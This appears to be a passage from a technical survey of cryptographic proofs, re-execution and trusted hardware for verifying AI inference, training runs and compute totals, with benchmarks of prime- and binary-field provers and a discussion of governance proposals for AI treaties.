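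"Right" here means within a tolerance for rounding. If the recorded inputs of a block give exactly 2.625 and rounding can account for an error of 0.01, a recorded output of 2.63 passes and one of 2.70 fails. Each check starts from the inputs that the serving program recorded, so small errors don't add up from one block to the next, and the tolerance can stay narrow. In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms among 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows from other steps.

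The guarantee depends on two thresholds, one for the share of the computation that is out of tolerance and one for the share of tokens that break the sampling rule. Both default to 50%. Song writes that at this setting a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every response "and still be accepted". Song chose the defaults with coarser cheating in mind, such as routing a whole request to a smaller model, which makes nearly every block wrong.

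The number of samples explains why the thresholds are so high. If half of the work is wrong, one random sample misses the problem with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^-105. That leaves a large margin against a provider who keeps retrying until the selection is favorable. If only 10% of the work is wrong, 105 samples all miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. A provider could make that many attempts, so ruling out this case takes many more samples.

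| Share of wrong work or tokens that the proof rules out | Samples in three pools | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 |

An auditor who knows what kind of cheating to expect can choose a row. Lowering the thresholds still wouldn't catch everything. Dropping earlier tokens that receive very little attention changes the output by no more than rounding does, so no tolerance that accepts honest providers can exclude it. Song estimates that this could save a provider 12 to 15% of the computation on Qwen3-4B at 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000. FlashProve-Next also leaves out some unusual cheats that Song considers too artificial to occur in practice, one of which could remove an estimated 70% of the work on the prompt. An auditor who expects a determined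 opponent, and not just a provider cutting costs, should give these exclusions more weight than Song does.

Sampling also hasn't yet made proofs fast in this system. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds. That was in the less demanding mode, where the random selection comes from outside and the provider has fewer chances to retry. Sable proves the full computation of a model about 50 times larger in 92.5 seconds, though it doesn't hide the weights. A test on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one type of check and used public pieces of the weights. The system does better on proof size, at 8 MiB.

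Other designs reduce proving time further by revealing more to the verifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) commits to a record of the computation in a Merkle tree and opens only the entries along randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds. The verifier sees every opened entry, so a provider with secret weights would need to know what the openings disclose over time.

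### Proving after the fact

An auditor can also require complete proofs for only a sample of replies. Proving one reply in a hundred with FlashProve would add roughly 70 to 95% to a provider's prefill computation, compared with roughly 70 to 95 times for proving every reply. In the earlier example of a provider who swaps models on 5% of requests, the auditor challenges 60 random replies. Sable proofs for those replies would cost about $4 and take an hour and a half on one graphics processor, assuming sequences of 4,096 tokens.

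The same 60 challenges would be less likely to expose a swap under FlashProve's default policy. Suppose the cheaper model picks the same next token as the committed model 80% of the time. If a proof checks only one token, the provider can give a valid proof for 80% of the swapped replies by running the committed model on the same window afterwards. Only one challenge in a hundred would then expose the swap, and the auditor would need about 300 challenges for a 95% chance of exposing it. A proof that covers the whole reply avoids this weakness, because a long reply from the cheaper model will almost certainly contain a token that the committed model wouldn't have chosen.

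The provider must not know which replies the auditor will select until it has sent them, and the auditor needs a reliable copy of each reply, for example from the customer. Otherwise the provider could run the committed model only for the selected requests and present its outputs as the original replies. If the client includes a fresh random value in every request, the provider also can't prepare replies in advance.

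*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same separation to whole data centers. Network taps capture evidence, which the system commits to immediately and evaluates later. The preferred evaluation method is to rerun the computation on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as the fallback "if and when they mature". Rerunning the computation takes much less computing power than proving it, but the isolated machines need the secret weights, so both sides have to trust the building and the people who guard it.

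Hardware attestation is another way to avoid most of the computation that proving requires. A processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, which, according to noze, shows that the computation ran in a measured environment. Google describes this kind of protection for its Private AI Compute service. With attestation, the auditor relies on the chip maker's keys and the chip's resistance to tampering, and has no mathematical check on the reply.

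## Proving a training run and the compute it used

A proof about an output involves one fixed set of weights. Training changes the weights at every step, so a proof about training has to cover each change, or at least a random sample of them.

### The training claim

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof must show that the final weights came from training the declared starting weights with a declared program on a committed data set. The program includes the rule for picking data, the measure of error (the loss), the rule for updating the weights (the optimizer) and settings such as the learning rate.

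Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 3. The only training example has the input 2 and the target 10, and the loss is the squared error. In each step, the program computes the slope of the loss, called the gradient, and subtracts one sixteenth of the gradient from the weight.

| Step | Weight before | Output | Error | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
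| 1 | 3 | 6 | −4 | −16 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | −2 | −8 | 4.5 |

The trainer claims that these two steps changed the weight from 3 to 4.5. The weight after step 1 and the weight before step 2 must have the same commitment. Otherwise the trainer could prove a correct step from 3 to 4 and an unrelated correct step from 7 to 6.

The claim has to include the data rule because without it, a trainer might skip most of the declared data or repeat one document a thousand times. The rounding rule matters too, because a program that stores whole numbers has to turn 4.5 into 4 or 5. The starting weights should come from a declared random seed or from a model with its own proof, since they could otherwise come from an undeclared earlier run.

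Committing to the training data prevents later changes to it but doesn't show what it contains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest opening random documents from the committed set inside the proof and running a public classifier on them. If the classifier flags none of 300 documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 1% of the whole set. One percent of a billion documents is still ten million, so this check works better for enforcing a limit on a common type of data than a ban on a few specific documents.

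### Why training takes more work to prove than inference

Inference consists of a forward pass, which runs from the model's input to its output. Training adds a backward pass, which runs from the output to the input and computes a gradient for every weight. For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass has two more, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights. A training step therefore has about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass on the same text, and the prover must also handle the derivatives of the non-linear steps.

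The optimizer then updates every weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares, and each update takes a square root and a division. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the averages add 810 billion numbers that the prover must carry from one step to the next and commit to.

Full training also produces new weights at every step, so the prover can't reuse one commitment to the weights, as it can for inference.

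Converting the model to integers is also riskier in training. An update smaller than half the gap between adjacent representable weights disappears in rounding. A small difference in one step changes the weights for all later steps, so an integer version of a long run may end with a different model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists as an open question whether integer formats that suit proofs keep training accurate.

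Proving the original floating-point arithmetic avoids the conversion but rules out the matrix shortcut described earlier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one multiplication and addition would take about 90 constraints. Processing 2,048 tokens through a single 16,384 × 16,384 matrix from Llama 3.1 405B would then require about 5 × 10^13 constraints. At the speed they assume, 1,024 graphics processors would need about 14 hours to prove this. The model has hundreds of such matrices, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

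They therefore propose checking 4,605 random entries of each product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. This reduces the forward and backward pass for the same 2,048 tokens to about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints for the whole model, which would take about seven hours on the 1,024 processors. But the product in this example has 33.5 million entries, so the check would find a single wrong entry only about once in 7,300 attempts. Sampling is therefore good evidence that the trainer did roughly the declared amount of work, but weaker evidence that nobody deliberately altered a few numbers.

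### Proofs of single training steps

The earliest practical systems proved the training of very small models. Liang and colleagues report that a 2023 proof for a logistic regression with about a thousand parameters took 600 seconds to generate, plus an hour for the commitments, and was 350 MB.

The same year, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved training steps for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Much of the work concerns ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and which field arithmetic can't express directly. For each input to ReLU, the prover commits to its absolute value and a sign bit. An input of −3, for example, becomes 3 and 0. Simple arithmetic then gives the input as 3 × (2 × 0 − 1) = −3 and the output as 3 × 0 = 0. A gradient of 5 arriving from the next layer becomes 5 × 0 = 0.

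Because these commitments fix the values between layers, the prover no longer has to work through the network in order. It can stack similar matrix products from different layers and training steps and prove them together. The part of the proof for these products grows with the logarithm of their number. With this method, proving one update on 64 images took less than a second on a graphics processor.

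Kaizen and ZKAudit, both from 2024, also prove training steps for image networks, but their published times are several minutes per step. Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, a network with about as many parameters as the one in zkDL. The two networks differ in structure, so the gap in proving time doesn't reflect the proof systems alone. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days. A trainer who has recorded the weights at every step can prove many steps in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

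Proving training became feasible for language models through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proved the forward pass, backward pass and update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Each step used a single training example, and the adapters changed only one type of matrix in each layer.

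LoRA makes proving easier because the prover can skip the gradients for the fixed weights and use one commitment to those weights for the whole run. When Xia and colleagues measured VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters, opening the commitment to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length. Opening the intermediate values took 6 seconds for 64 tokens and 55 seconds for 2,048. These savings don't apply to training a model from scratch, which has no fixed weights.

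Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes 5,000 times as long as the plain step for 64 tokens and 11,100 times as long for 2,048. The second ratio looks too high. The proof for 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, so the plain step would have taken 23 milliseconds. Even at an A100's peak speed, the forward pass alone takes about 90 milliseconds. Their other figure for VeriLoRA, about a thousand times, is more plausible.

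*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* is faster, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but it uses two to four graphics processors. It also combines the proofs for all steps into one certificate, which the auditor can check in under 0.2 seconds. It does this by recursion, in which a new proof shows that the earlier proofs are valid, so the auditor checks only the last one.

The next table compares the published times.

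| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | One update on 64 images | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | One training step | 328 seconds |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | One adapter update on one example | 122 to 249 seconds |
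| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion | One evaluation, no training step | 41 to 131 seconds |

zkDL, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT all work over large prime fields, because their commitments use elliptic curves.

### Proving the result instead of the run

zkLLMPoT, the system from October 2026 mentioned earlier, proves how well the finished model does and doesn't prove any training steps. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss on a type of text, and the range of values it will accept. It picks the test sequences only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test.

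Suppose a company says it has adapted a general model to biomedical text. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training reduced the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could therefore test the claim by requiring a loss below 1.15. A model that passes is good at biomedical text, but the company could have bought it from someone else.

The auditor can also choose other measures, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, which can serve as a test of fairness. A very low loss on one document suggests that the model has memorized it, which is useful to an auditor who suspects that a trainer used forbidden data. The loss doesn't prove whether the model was trained on the document, though, since a model can learn from a document without memorizing it, and some documents are easy to predict anyway.

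Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds with 13 billion. They timed each type of operation separately on artificial data and added up the results. Softmax accounts for more than half of the time in the smaller models. Committing to the weights, which is done once per model, takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. The proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and the auditor checks them in less than half a second.

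zkLLMPoT certifies a much larger model in less time than Kaizen or ZKAudit takes to prove one training step. Liang and colleagues draw this conclusion about earlier systems in general, but zkDL proves a step of its much smaller network in less than a second. All three earlier systems also prove something about the training, which zkLLMPoT doesn't. zkLLMPoT may be enough for an auditor who cares only about a model's abilities.

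### Counting operations

Once a proof establishes the architecture and the number of training tokens, a verifier can calculate the number of operations. Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta has published the sizes of its weight matrices.

| Matrices | Size of each | Number | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, queries and outputs | 16,384 × 16,384 | 2 in each of 126 layers | 67.6 billion |
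| Attention, keys and values | 16,384 × 1,024 | 2 in each of 126 layers | 4.2 billion |
| Feed-forward | 16,384 × 53,248 | 3 in each of 126 layers | 329.8 billion |
| Final output | 16,384 × 128,256 | 1 | 2.1 billion |
| All | | | 403.7 billion |

For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes two more of each, which makes six operations per weight. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 403.7 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure.

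The 2024 text of Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this threshold as still in force in June 2026. The Llama run used almost four times that amount, or 38% of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order.

Closer to a threshold, the result can depend on what counts as an operation. The calculation above leaves out the comparison of tokens in attention, which would add about 8% at a text length of 8,192 tokens, or 4% if the software skips pairs that the model doesn't use. Many trainers also save memory by discarding intermediate values and running the forward pass again when they need them, so the chips perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six. A run with 9 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule would come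 to 1.2 × 10^25 if the repeated work counts, which is above the EU threshold. The US order counted both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the EU text mentions only floating-point ones.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would count operations inside the proof. Before training, the trainer commits to a maximum. The proof for each step adds that step's operations, which follow from the committed architecture, to a running total and checks that the total is still below the maximum. If a step processes 16 million tokens, the Llama model adds about 3.9 × 10^19 operations per step and reaches 10^25 after about 258,000 steps. The counter takes only one addition and one comparison per step, so nearly all of the work goes into proving that the steps took place.

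### What the count leaves out

Meta trained the Llama model on 16,384 H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If they ran at 40% of this speed, the run took about 67 days. In the other 298 days of the year, the same cluster could perform another 1.7 × 10^26 operations, enough for an undeclared run above either threshold. Even a perfect proof of the declared run would give the auditor no information about those days.

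Even for a declared model, the proof covers only the steps that led to the final weights. A developer might start ten runs, stop nine after a few weeks and declare the tenth. Whether the nine count toward a threshold is a legal question, but the proof can't reveal them. The same is true of small experiments to find good settings and of training data that another large model generated.

A developer could also use hardware elsewhere, for example by renting processors in another country. Moreover, a valid proof does not guarantee that anyone used as much compute as the auditor would expect, a general limit that Xia and colleagues point out for proofs of inference.

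Undeclared runs and discarded experiments make the true compute total larger than the proved one, which matters when the total is compared with a threshold. A developer who wants to exaggerate, for example to impress investors, instead has an incentive to make the proved total larger than the true one.

### The place of proofs in governance proposals

Baker and colleagues look for ways states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They describe six largely independent layers of verification and think the best approach is to combine several.

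- Security features in AI chips could record which programs the chips run.
- Network taps could copy the data that chips send each other, for comparison with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure a data center's power use and show whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
- Whistleblower programs could encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees and look for contradictions.
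- Intelligence agencies could search for hidden data centers and other violations.

The six layers do not include zero-knowledge proofs. The paper lists these proofs with related work on confidential audits, next to Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that protect data during processing. It considers Confidential Computing possibly "highly applicable". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute part of this caution about proofs to the computation they require, since Baker and colleagues put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. The layers also address a problem that proofs do not solve, because power meters and whistleblowers could reveal a training run that nobody declared. However, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done on them, and nobody knows how well the measures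 that rely on people would work.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes rerunning recorded work on isolated machines as the preferred check. Proofs would replace these reruns if they became fast enough, because then the other side's machines would not have to handle secret data.

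The inspecting side picks the records at random, so the number of checks it needs doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If all 3,000 records it checks are correct, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all records are false. Cankaya therefore expects proofs to become useful once each audit period has room for hundreds or thousands of them.

Cankaya also doubts that compute totals are very useful by themselves, because the number of operations that went into a model doesn't show whether its owner uses it for something an agreement forbids. In the working paper, Cankaya therefore calls for evidence that identifies each piece of work the servers do. A regulator with a legal threshold needs less than this, so the objection matters more for treaties between rivals than for domestic law.

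Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make proofs the center of their plan. They argue that trainers will accept verification only if it adds a single-digit percentage to the cost of a run. To stay within that limit, the trainer proves only a sample of the steps. At every step, it records hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer and temporarily stores the weights. The auditor picks steps at random, either during the run or afterwards, and the trainer recomputes and proves those steps. The auditor's own network taps provide an independent record, so the trainer can't invent a run.

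The largest expense is making the training reproducible by fixing the order in which the graphics processors add numbers. This slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests. Recording the hashes would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%. Storage is cheap by comparison, although the weights of the Llama model take up 810 GB at every step, or 81 TB for the last hundred steps. For a run with a budget of $100 million, the total added cost would be about $2 million to $10 million.

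This estimate is optimistic for the largest runs. The tests of reproducible training used a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. Some ways of splitting a large model across processors lose 64 to 89% of their communication speed when the order is fixed. The backward pass of attention alone can take 23 to 82% longer, and the slowdown is greatest for long texts. The plan also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training in several data centers, although leading developers use all three.

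The biggest gap is that nobody has yet proved backpropagation for a complete language model in its original floating-point arithmetic, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report. Their first goal is to do so for a model with a million parameters. They call this problem the riskiest of their thirteen open problems, since a failure would force them to redesign the protocol. That risk makes their estimate of about 36 months to a working prototype uncertain.

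### Trusted hardware and re-execution

For checking a declared run, proofs compete with re-execution and with trusted hardware, which uses the chip attestation described earlier.

| | Proof | Re-execution | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor relies on | Mathematics, the verifier's code and an honest source for the commitments | The machines that repeat the work and the people who guard them | The chip maker's keys and the chip's resistance to tampering |
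| Work for each checked step | About a thousand times the step or more for large models | About one repetition | Very little |
| Who handles the secret weights | Only the developer | The developer and the isolated machines | Only the developer's chips |
| Main obstacle today | No proof of full training at scale | Exact reproducibility and secure machines | Trust in the manufacturer and its suppliers |

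Re-execution has the advantage of working on the original floating-point program. Cankaya says the second machine doesn't need the same type of chip, as long as the developer records the details that affect rounding, such as the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. For training, the machine also needs the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the data for the chosen step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses protocols that accept a result unless someone repeats the work and objects. It says training makes these protocols' difficulties worse and leaves open which method has the lowest overhead.

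Trusted hardware is the fastest option, and some versions of the chip features it needs are already common. Its weakness is that it depends on a few manufacturers. A company's customers may accept that, but Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to, because each would suspect the other of influencing its chip makers. Designing new chips for verification would take six to ten years, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

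A developer can also combine the methods. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passed between the model's blocks during training and later reruns randomly chosen blocks in trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Replacing the trusted hardware with proofs would not change the recording or storage, so a developer could keep these records now and generate the proofs when they become affordable.

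Re-execution is currently more practical than proofs for a regulator that can send inspectors into a data center. Proofs have the clearest advantage when the developer won't give anyone else's machine access to the weights and the auditor doesn't trust the developer's chips.

None of the three governance proposals relies on binary fields. Baker and colleagues don't include a proof system among their layers, and Cankaya leaves the choice of system open. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Baby Bear, a 31-bit prime field, but ask whether representing the numbers differently could reduce the 90 constraints per multiplication and addition to between 30 and 50. A binary field would make the shifting and rounding easier but the multiplication harder, so it isn't obvious which field would be better. The network records in their plan suit binary fields better because they use SHA-256 hashes.

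## Estimating the cost of proving in each field

Developers of binary-field systems mostly publish speeds for hashing, while the published speeds for proofs about neural networks come from prime-field systems. An auditor who wants to know which field takes less work therefore has to compare figures for different computations, on different machines and at different levels of security.

### Reading a prover benchmark

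Batch size can change a prover's speed by a large factor. In large batches, Setty's BinarySpartan proves 401,000 SHA-256 compressions per second. A compression is one run of the hash function's core on a 64-byte block. BinarySpartan takes 6.2 milliseconds to prove the hash of a single 2 KiB message, which needs 33 compressions, so the rate is only about 5,300 per second, or 75 times lower. The single-message time comes from *csp benchmarks*, a suite of small tasks that records proving time, peak memory, proof size and the size of any preprocessed data. The suite's standard machine is an Apple M1, so a slower processor may explain part of the gap. Small-batch figures are more relevant to an auditor who wants one proof at a time.

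Which hash function is faster to prove also depends on the unit. BinarySpartan proves 401,000 SHA-256 compressions per second but only 287,000 runs of Keccak's core function. However, a run of Keccak usually takes in 136 bytes, compared with 64 for a SHA-256 compression, so the system proves the hashing of about 39 MB of data per second with Keccak and 26 MB with SHA-256.

Developers also choose which steps to time. In the SHA-512 example from binius-zk, the program takes 2.99 seconds to build the circuit, 0.62 for setup, 0.014 to make the witness and 0.129 to make the proof. A benchmark could report 0.13 seconds for the proof alone or 3.75 seconds for all four steps. The lower figure is fair for a prover that reuses the circuit many times. Solberg's 92.5 seconds for a Sable proof leaves out the commitment to the weights and a one-time compilation. The first proof on a new machine took 1,530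 seconds.

A developer can make a prover faster by accepting larger proofs. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK*, an older comparison on one desktop processor, ran Plonky3 with two versions of its error-correcting code. When the code doubled the length of the data, Plonky3 proved 17,350 compressions of the hash function BLAKE3 per second, with a proof of 9.85 MB. When the code quadrupled the length, the rate fell to 10,750 per second and the proof shrank to 5.1 MB. The comparison describes its Plonky3 rates as "a bit optimistic" because the extension field is too small for 128 bits of proven soundness. It lists 100 bits of proven soundness for Binius.

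Memory limits how much a prover can do at once. In the same comparison, Plonky3 needed 42 GB to prove 65,536 runs of Keccak, while Binius needed 8.5 GB. Plonky3 could not prove twice as many runs on a machine with 64 GB.

### The record for hashing

Flock and BinarySpartan have the fastest published rates for proving standard hash functions. The table gives the number of compressions, or for Keccak the number of runs of its core function, that each system proves per second.

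| System | Processor | BLAKE3 | SHA-256 | Keccak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | Apple M4 Max, 1 core | 82,100 | 42,100 | 30,700 |
| Flock | Apple M4 Max, 10 cores | over 660,000 | | |
| flock-zorch | RTX 5090 graphics processor | 211,000 | | 84,000 |
| BinarySpartan, August 2026 | Apple M4 Max, 12 cores | 547,000 | 255,000 | |
| BinarySpartan, September 2026 | Apple M4 Max, 12 cores | 872,000 | 401,000 | 287,000 |

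BinarySpartan's figures include witness generation. Its rates for BLAKE3 and SHA-256 rose by almost 60% between Setty's page of 27 August and the revised paper of 3 September. Flock's best rates are no higher than BinarySpartan's, and to reach them Flock needs 1.9 times as much memory as BinarySpartan on BLAKE3 and 5.3 times as much on Keccak.

On one core, Flock takes roughly 170 times as long to prove SHA-256 as the processor takes to compute it, and 245 times as long for Keccak. Rothblum explains that the baseline doesn't use Apple's dedicated instructions for these functions and computes one hash at a time. A faster baseline would make the overhead larger. By comparison, general-purpose systems that prove arbitrary programs have overheads of ten thousand to a million times.

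FlashProve has an overhead of 72 to 94 times and Sable 41 to 50 times, both lower than Flock's, although they work over prime fields. These ratios depend on the workload as much as the prover, since matrix products take a lot of work to compute and relatively little to prove.

Hashing rates from two years ago are of little use now. In his 2024 talk, Posen reported that Binius proved 4,096 runs of Keccak in 8.1 seconds on 11 cores, or about 500 per second. a16z crypto expected a fully optimized version to exceed 5,000 per second on one thread. Flock now proves hashes at six times that rate on one core.

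### How much of the speed comes from the field

At what Setty calls comparable security, BinarySpartan is 16.3 to 37.8 times faster than Plonky3, which uses a prime field. But it is also faster than two other binary-field systems, by 6.3 to 15.7 times for Binius64 and 4 times for Hashcaster, which supports only Keccak. The choice of field therefore explains only part of BinarySpartan's lead over Plonky3.

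*The Small-Field Turn in Succinct Proofs* (Skatharoudis, 2026) surveys the move from 256-bit primes to smaller primes and binary fields. It finds that vendors' own benchmarks dominate the topic, and it calls the lack of a controlled comparison across fields the area's "sharpest empirical gap". Such a comparison would have to use the same computation, machine and security level for every field, with equally well-optimized software.

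*Benchmark Hash in SNARK* at least runs all its provers on the same machine, and three of them use the same hash function. The table shows its results for batches of 16,384 on four threads.

| Prover and hash function | Field | Runs per second | Proof size | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plonky3, Keccak | 31-bit prime | 2,030 | 4.5 MB | 10.6 GB |
| Binius, Keccak | Binary | 2,930 | 0.59 MB | 2.1 GB |
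| Hashcaster, Keccak | Binary | 36,320 | 0.66 MB | 0.33 GB |
| Plonky3, Poseidon2 | 31-bit prime | 965,010 | 2.1 MB | 0.045 GB |

Hashcaster was 12 times faster than Binius, although it left out a minor step of Keccak. Both used the same field and, in this test, the same commitment scheme. Binius was only 1.4 times faster than Plonky3, but its proofs were much smaller and it used a fifth of the memory.

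Proving speed depends heavily on the hash function. In the last row, Plonky3 proved Poseidon2, which consists of prime-field arithmetic, about 475 times as fast as Keccak. Its Poseidon2 rate on four threads was also higher than BinarySpartan's rate for BLAKE3 on 12 cores. A developer who is free to choose the hash function therefore doesn't need a binary field to prove hashes quickly.

Rothblum gives two reasons for using standard hash functions anyway. First, cryptographers have tested them for longer, while the algebraic structure of functions like Poseidon has repeatedly allowed attacks. Second, such an algebraic function is efficient only in proof systems over one particular field. An auditor may also have to use a standard hash function, for example if the proof must match a SHA-256 hash that someone else recorded.

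### Why hashing rates don't apply to matrix products

BLAKE3 consists of XORs, rotations and additions of 32-bit words. In a binary field, only the carries in the additions need AND constraints. *PoSME* (2026), a design that uses a binary-field proof of BLAKE3, counts 7,168 ANDs per compression. That count treats a sum of three words as a single addition, but with ordinary adders such a sum takes two ANDs per bit, which raises the total to about 10,750.

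At 872,000 compressions per second, BinarySpartan therefore proves roughly 9.4 billion ANDs per second. The Qwen2.5-32B matrix product from earlier has 580 billion multiplications of 8-bit numbers, and each takes about 120 ANDs by the schoolbook method. If every AND took as long to prove as one in BLAKE3, this product would take about two hours. Proving all 192 products of this size in the model would take more than two weeks, while Sable proves the whole model in 92.5 seconds.

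This estimate is rough because BinarySpartan ran on a laptop and Sable on a server's graphics processor, and because a designer could use a better method of multiplication. But the estimated gap is a factor of about 15,000, far more than the difference in hardware can explain. Most of the gap comes from losing the sumcheck shortcut for matrix products. With one-bit weights and inputs, the same estimate gives about a minute per product.

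Nobody has published benchmark results for a binary-field SNARK on a neural network, or on any other computation that consists mostly of integer multiplications. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) tested the same set of small networks on six proof systems, none of which uses binary fields.

The closest evidence concerns commitments to wider data. In 2024 Irreducible measured the binary-field commitment scheme on 16.8 million elements of different sizes.

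| Size of each element | Time to commit | Time to prove an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.027 seconds | 0.080 seconds |
| 8 bits | 0.30 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1.26 seconds | 2.65 seconds |

Committing to 8-bit elements took 11 times as long as committing to single bits, so packing helps less with a network's weights than with a hash function's bits. Irreducible reports committing to single bits about 50 times faster than Plonky2, according to *Binary Tower Fields*, a blog post that checks the company's claims. Plonky2 uses 64-bit elements, so packing alone could explain a speedup of up to 64 times. For 8-bit weights, packing could explain a speedup of at most 8 times, or about 4 times compared with a 31-bit prime field.

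A faster commitment would also reduce only part of the proving time. In Solberg's measurements for 4,096 tokens, the pass that computes each layer's values and commits to them takes about a sixth of Sable's time per layer. Most of the rest goes to sumcheck and lookups.

### Where an AI audit needs hashing

Every hash-based prover computes hashes to build its Merkle trees. This is ordinary computation, so a prover over any field can use a fast standard hash function, as Sable does with BLAKE3. Provers that use Poseidon take much longer on this step. *ZKPU* (2026), a design for a custom chip, puts Poseidon hashing at roughly 70% of the running time of hash-based provers such as Plonky2.

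A prover needs to prove a hash only when the hash is part of the claim. In South and colleagues' scheme, for example, the proof must show that the secret weights produce the published hash H(W). A model with 32.5 billion one-byte weights fills about 508 million 64-byte blocks. At BinarySpartan's rates, proving the hashing alone would take about 10 minutes with BLAKE3 and 21 minutes with SHA-256. Sable avoids this step because its Merkle root is already the commitment that the proof opens.

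The time needed to prove claims about training records depends mostly on the amount of data. At 26 MB per second, proving the SHA-256 hash of one gigabyte of network records would take about 39 seconds. Proving the hash of Llama 3.1 405B's weights at a single training step, which take up 810 GB, would take almost nine hours. Merkle paths need far less work. Proving that 300 documents belong to a set of a billion takes about 9,000 hashes for the paths, plus those for the documents themselves. BinarySpartan proves 9,000 hashes in a small fraction of a second if they are part of a large batch.

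These times cover only the hashing. A proof would also have to show that the model used the hashed data.

### Checking one proof inside another

Hashing also matters when shrinking a large proof. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and Solberg plans to replace it with a short proof that Sable's verifier would accept the original. The short proof has to cover everything the verifier computes, including 4.22 million BLAKE3 compressions. About 1.7 million of these produce the random challenges, and the other 2.5 million check Merkle trees. For 16,384 tokens, the verifier computes 9.19 million compressions.

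Solberg has built the BLAKE3 part of this second proof in Sable's 31-bit prime field. A 32-bit word doesn't fit in one field element, so the prover splits it into four bytes and proves each XOR with a lookup table. One compression takes 5,344 committed elements, or about 166,000 bits. The batch sizes in *flock-zorch* imply that Flock uses 16,384 bits per compression, about a tenth as many.

The next table compares the proving times.

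| System | Hardware | Time per compression | Time for 4.22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, figure in the abstract | RTX PRO 6000 | 2.8 microseconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Sable, blocks of 65,536 | RTX PRO 6000 | 2.4 microseconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Sable, blocks of 262,144 | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.3 microseconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Flock | M4 Max, 10 cores | 1.5 microseconds | 6.4 seconds |
| flock-zorch | RTX 5090 | 4.7 microseconds | 20 seconds |
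| BinarySpartan | M4 Max, 12 cores | 1.1 microseconds | 4.8 seconds |

When hashing in large blocks, Sable on a server's graphics processor is nearly as fast as BinarySpartan, the binary-field system, on a laptop's much weaker processor. One would expect this advantage for a hash function. But Sable's hashing would add only 6% to the 92.5 seconds for the main proof, so faster hashing would save little time overall.

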